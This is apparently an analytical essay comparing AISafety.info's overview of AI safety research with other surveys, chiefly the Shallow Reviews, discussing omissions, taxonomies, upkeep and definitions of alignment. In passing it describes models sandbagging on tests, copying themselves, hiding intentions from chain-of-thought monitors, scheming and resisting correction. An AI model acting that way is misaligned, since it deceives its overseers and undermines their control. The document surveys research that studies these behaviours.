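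The organisation list also omits Transluce, which builds agents that find other models' failures, and Sequent, a newer group. In *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* (2026), Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett name Sequent as probably one of the few working on alignment, along with ARC and some scattered individuals. They think most of the AI safety community does indirect work, such as control, policy or testing models' abilities. By that standard, METR and several other entries would have to come off the list. Their definition is strict, though, and they allow that research into how misalignment arises might partly count.

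### Why the lists age

Research groups change faster than the kinds of research they do. The puzzle of the $5 and $10 bills is as good an introduction to agent foundations as it was in 2019, although MIRI, where much of that work began, now works on other things. A list of groups goes out of date whenever one of them splits, closes, hires a new director or changes focus, and with 27 entries this happens several times a year.

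Somebody therefore has to check for changes. AISafety.com, a separate site that keeps directories of AI safety resources, used to make corrections as its team heard of them. Robertson explains in *Bryce Robertson's quick takes* that the team has added scheduled, thorough sweeps through every entry to catch what it would otherwise miss. AISafety.info relies more on readers to report problems in comments. The project has also looked for ready-made text. Commenting on *A brief overview of AI safety alignment orgs fields*, a survey on the EA Forum, someone from the project asked to use it as "seed content" for the site, which is a quick way to start a list, though somebody still has to maintain it.

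A date of last review would at least warn readers that a page might be out of date, but the site doesn't give one. The organisation list had none in May 2026, and the page about ARC had none in June 2026.

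## Other overviews of the field and where they differ

AISafety.info is one of many attempts to map AI safety research. The *Methodology* page on the Shallow Review's website lists 18 other reviews and taxonomies, but not AISafety.info. People who write overviews disagree about how to sort the research, how much of it to include, whether to criticise it, and who should keep the overview up to date.

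### The earlier overviews

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher now at Google DeepMind, sorted the field by motivation in *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (2021), so describing a project in his scheme usually means saying why people do it. Some researchers try to prevent a specific scenario in which AI causes a catastrophe. Others have a plan for building safe AI, or do work that should help however AI develops, such as interpretability.

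Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's 2022 survey of technical alignment is organized by group. They knew of Nanda's overview and five others, but thought nobody had written a good account of who was doing what and why. The survey took about 75 hours and covers 24 groups and individuals, or about three hours each. Larsen wrote roughly 85% of it, and Lifland wrote the rest. They warned that the people they described hadn't endorsed the summaries, and that they didn't know most academic work well. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. For example, it puts Anthropic's technical staff at about 35, with a question mark.

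The first Shallow Review followed in 2023 with about 200 links. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, by technicalities, Stag and colleagues, came out on 29 December 2024 with about 300. Its writers spent around an hour on each entry. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a grant of only $5,000 for updating the 2023 edition.

### The 2025 Shallow Review

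*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has about 800 links, partly because the field had grown and partly because the team looked harder. It covers the year to 30 November 2025. The writers call it shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the subject and spent only about two hours on each entry. They want the review to help readers look up a half-remembered idea, see the standard objections to it, and find someone who knows more. They use only public information and leave out policy and AI misuse, among other things.

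The team collected every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and every post on the Alignment Forum. A language model filtered more than 3,000 links and assigned them to agendas, but it systematically missed things, so people went through the results by hand. The team also asked AI to build the categories from the papers, but was not impressed by the results. Ten friends read a draft of about 80 pages, and the team then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

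Some mistakes still got through in the entry on AE Studio. It gave invented titles for three of the company's papers, although the links led to real ones, and it cited a nonexistent critique at an obvious placeholder address. After someone from the company pointed out the invented titles, the team corrected the entry and said that people had written the whole review, using language models only for narrow tasks.

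There seems to be no 2026 edition as of early December 2026. It isn't late by the standard of the 2024 edition, but the team may be changing the format. After the 2025 edition came out, someone who appears to be from the team replied that the team was thinking of updating the review in real time.

### Looking up two topics in both places

AISafety.info's introduction to interpretability explains to newcomers why looking inside a model might reveal deception, and uses the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars to show why this is difficult. It says little about who works on interpretability or how well the work is going.

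The 2025 Shallow Review has 14 entries on interpretability, in a section it says "isn't very conceptually clean". The entry on sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders, describes the aim as splitting up "the polysemantic activations of the residual stream". Few newcomers could follow that without first reading something like AISafety.info's page on polysemantic neurons. But the entry estimates that 50 to 100 people work on sparse coding full-time, and it lists 44 papers and posts along with five critiques. According to the title of one critique, sparse autoencoders can "interpret" networks whose weights are random. The maps that highlight parts of an image have a similar weakness.

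The Shallow Review explains how agent foundations research is hoped to lead to safer AI, which AISafety.info's answer does not. In what the review calls a theory of change, researchers would first work out what agents are and what it means for one to be aligned, whatever it is made of. They would then look for proofs that some kinds of aligned system are impossible and for conditions that any aligned system must meet. Finally, they would use these results to design AI that stays safe even when it reflects on itself.

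The entry names eight researchers but doesn't explain any of the problems they work on. It also has no critiques, funders or staff estimate, which someone thinking of joining the field would want. The entry on the learning-theoretic agenda, which AISafety.info's agenda list barely describes, is more complete. It says the theory should cover both humans and the AIs we want, names a critic and the funders, and estimates a staff of three.

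### What the overview page leaves out

Estimates in the 2025 Shallow Review suggest that very different numbers of people work on the topics under the overview page's four headings, although the headings look equally important. The estimates also suggest that some large areas have no heading on the page.

| Entry in the 2025 Shallow Review | Estimated full-time staff | Closest heading on the overview page |
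|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | more than 500 | Prosaic alignment |
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | Interpretability |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | Agent foundations |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 | Brain-based AI |
| Capability evaluations | 100 or more | None |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10–100 | None |
| Data filtering | 10–50 | None |

These are rough guesses, and the largest, for iterative alignment, is the most debatable. Iterative alignment means adjusting a model by optimising its output, which most AI companies do to make their products usable. The team counts the employees who do this as alignment staff only "in some sense". Even if the true figure were a tenth as large, it would still be many times the figure for brain-like AGI.

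The overview page's biggest omission is evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, for example whether it can copy itself to another computer or deliberately does badly on a test to hide an ability. The Shallow Review's team gave evaluations their own top-level section in 2025 because there were so many. Thomas and Eli described Beth Barnes's tests of whether language models could seek power back in 2022, so the page's age doesn't explain the omission. A better defence is that evaluations measure a problem without solving it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* says they are arguably not safety work in themselves, though they are a useful input to it.

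That defence doesn't work for model specifications, which are written descriptions of the values and rules a model should follow. Developers train models on them and can then measure misbehaviour against them. This is alignment on almost any definition, and so is data filtering, at least when it removes material that teaches bad behaviour. Developers also filter out dangerous knowledge, such as material useful for making weapons, before training begins. Anyone who downloads an open model can easily undo its safety training, but it's harder to teach the model something it never learned.

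A newer topic is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another AI reads the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer and looks for signs of deception. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing, and several critiques in the 2025 Shallow Review report cases where it doesn't. Another recent topic is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. The Shallow Review calls this a new agenda, so the overview page, written in 2023, could hardly have included it. The page also doesn't cover AI control, now a sizeable area of research.

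### How to sort the research

The 2024 Shallow Review named many of its entries after groups, such as Simplex, Cadenza and Timaeus. The 2025 edition made its categories "less charisma-based and more about solution type". It lists Simplex's work under the structure of a model's internal representations and Cadenza's under lie detectors. A category like "lie detectors" would still make sense if Cadenza closed or changed direction.

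The team also changed its main division, which used to separate understanding models from controlling them. But *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* notes that much interpretability research aims at control or alignment anyway. The 2025 edition instead separates black-box work, which deals with a model's behaviour, from white-box work, which looks inside the model. The team says it made the change to fit shifts in the field and expects to revise the categories again.

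*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoc at CHAI, divides the field into eight areas. Alignment is only one of them, and the others include security, robustness and formal methods. Agent foundations is listed under formal methods, together with proving that software is safe. The taxonomy also includes privacy, watermarking and the theft of models, which AISafety.info's overview page doesn't mention. The postdoc warns that the amount of detail on each topic mostly reflects their own familiarity with it. When a commenter offered a similar taxonomy based on work at AI companies, the postdoc replied that their own leaned towards academia.

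Anthropic published its 2025 list of recommended research directions for a different purpose, to tell other researchers what it would like them to work on. The 2025 Shallow Review counts the list as part of Anthropic's public alignment agenda and records no such agenda for OpenAI. Such a list is useful to someone who wants to work with the company but a poor guide to how much work each topic already gets.

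*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, is the newest of these overviews. It starts with assessing risk, so evaluations come first, and then follows the steps of an engineering project: deciding what a system is for, building it, and checking that it works as specified. It also sorts its priorities by policy area, so officials can find the relevant ones without knowing the technical categories.

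Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts agendas by which core difficulties they might help with, using a list drawn up by the researcher known as davidad. It finds 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values, but only 6 for the tendency of goal-seeking systems to resist correction. The 2025 review also tags many entries by how difficult alignment would have to be for the work to matter.

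The team had to guess at many of these tags, and researchers don't always agree with them. In 2024 Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, told the team it had tagged his research with too pessimistic a case. He also replaced its estimate of 1 to 10 staff with 2. Still, tags let readers sort one index in several ways, whereas a short page can have only one arrangement. AISafety.info's arrangement is reasonable for someone who doesn't yet know the names of the problems.

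### Disagreement about the word "alignment"

All these schemes depend on what counts as alignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that researchers use the word for several goals that can conflict. For any definition, they ask what we are trying to align and with what. Svarc works at Arb Research, which produces the Shallow Review.

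Alignment can mean that a model's behaviour on particular tasks matches its developers' intentions. In this sense, a chatbot that makes up facts is misaligned. A second sense applies some outside standard to AI in its social setting. A recommendation system that maximises clicks, as its designers intended, would then be misaligned if it made people addicted or polarised. The third sense concerns what highly capable future systems will try to achieve, and the aim is to stop them taking control from humans. AISafety.info deals almost entirely with this third kind of alignment.

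The paper's main example of a conflict is research that makes models state fewer falsehoods. This reduces misinformation, but Jha and colleagues note that someone worried about a takeover might object, because a model that understands its situation better could also be better at scheming. They have no measurements of this and list it as a question for future experiments. Another of their examples seems stronger to methodical readers because it concerns a known training problem. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them, which would make it look more reliable but harder to supervise.

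The paper accepts that some projects serve more than one of the goals, including data filtering and evaluations by outside testers. But an evaluation still has to test for something in particular, and a regulator worried about racial bias learns little from a test of whether a model can copy itself. People therefore need to say which goal they mean. The goals may still rarely conflict in practice, and the paper leaves that question to later research.

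They also argue that because almost nobody wants an AI takeover, researchers who prefer other goals must find a takeover implausible. This doesn't seem to follow, since a researcher could take the danger seriously and still think present harms are more urgent, or that nobody yet knows how to do useful work on future ones.

A newcomer who learns the word "alignment" from AISafety.info and then opens a paper on "aligning" an image model may find that it is only about writing accurate captions. The authors recommend that researchers say what they are aligning and with what. An introductory page could do the same in a sentence.

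### Whether to judge the work

Thomas and Eli gave their opinion of nearly every approach. Thomas thought ARC's work on getting models to report what they know was among the most promising. He doubted that Anthropic's interpretability research would scale to very large models, but said that an example of networks becoming easier to interpret as they grew would change his mind. He thought deep learning had about a 95% chance of scaling to human-level AI, so he doubted CHAI's main approach, in which an AI defers to people because it is unsure what they want. He thought the hard part was getting a neural network to try to do what people want at all.

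Opinions like these help because readers can see the assumptions behind them. A reader who is less confident in deep learning than the two writers can see why CHAI's approach might deserve more credit. The writers sometimes disagreed, which also helps, although they warned that they held many of their views weakly.

The Shallow Review links to other people's critiques and mostly avoids giving its own verdicts, but choosing which critiques to link also takes judgement. One reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* complained that a linked critique of "guaranteed safe AI", which tries to prove that a system's outputs are safe, gave no concrete reasons. The team kept the link and added a footnote recording the complaint. The same reader said that another item listed as a critique was actually a summary.

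Careful criticism also takes a lot of time. A researcher who had written detailed responses to roughly three other people's agendas said each took about 100 hours. At that rate, responding to the roughly 70 agendas in the 2025 edition would take one person about 7,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

### Who should keep it current

A reader of the 2023 Shallow Review suggested turning it into a community wiki, where researchers would describe their own work and keep the descriptions up to date. The reader noted that someone would have to decide which entries were legitimate, and proposed voting as one way. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, another reader suggested a public repository where researchers could submit changes to their entries.

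Researchers do seem willing to help. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the 2024 edition had dropped his work on brain-like AI, and the team restored it. They also included Altair's corrections. But people have little reason to list the best objections to their own research, and a wiki that relied on Conjecture for updates might have missed its closure. The 2025 Shallow Review listed Conjecture among the organisations with no public safety research that year, several months before the closure was announced.

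The Shallow Review combines the two methods by doing its own search and then asking researchers to check the results. It estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year and expects that a list this detailed will eventually be too much to compile by hand, even with help from language models. AISafety.info's organisation list is smaller and easier to maintain. At two hours an entry, checking all 27 entries once a year would take 54 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work.
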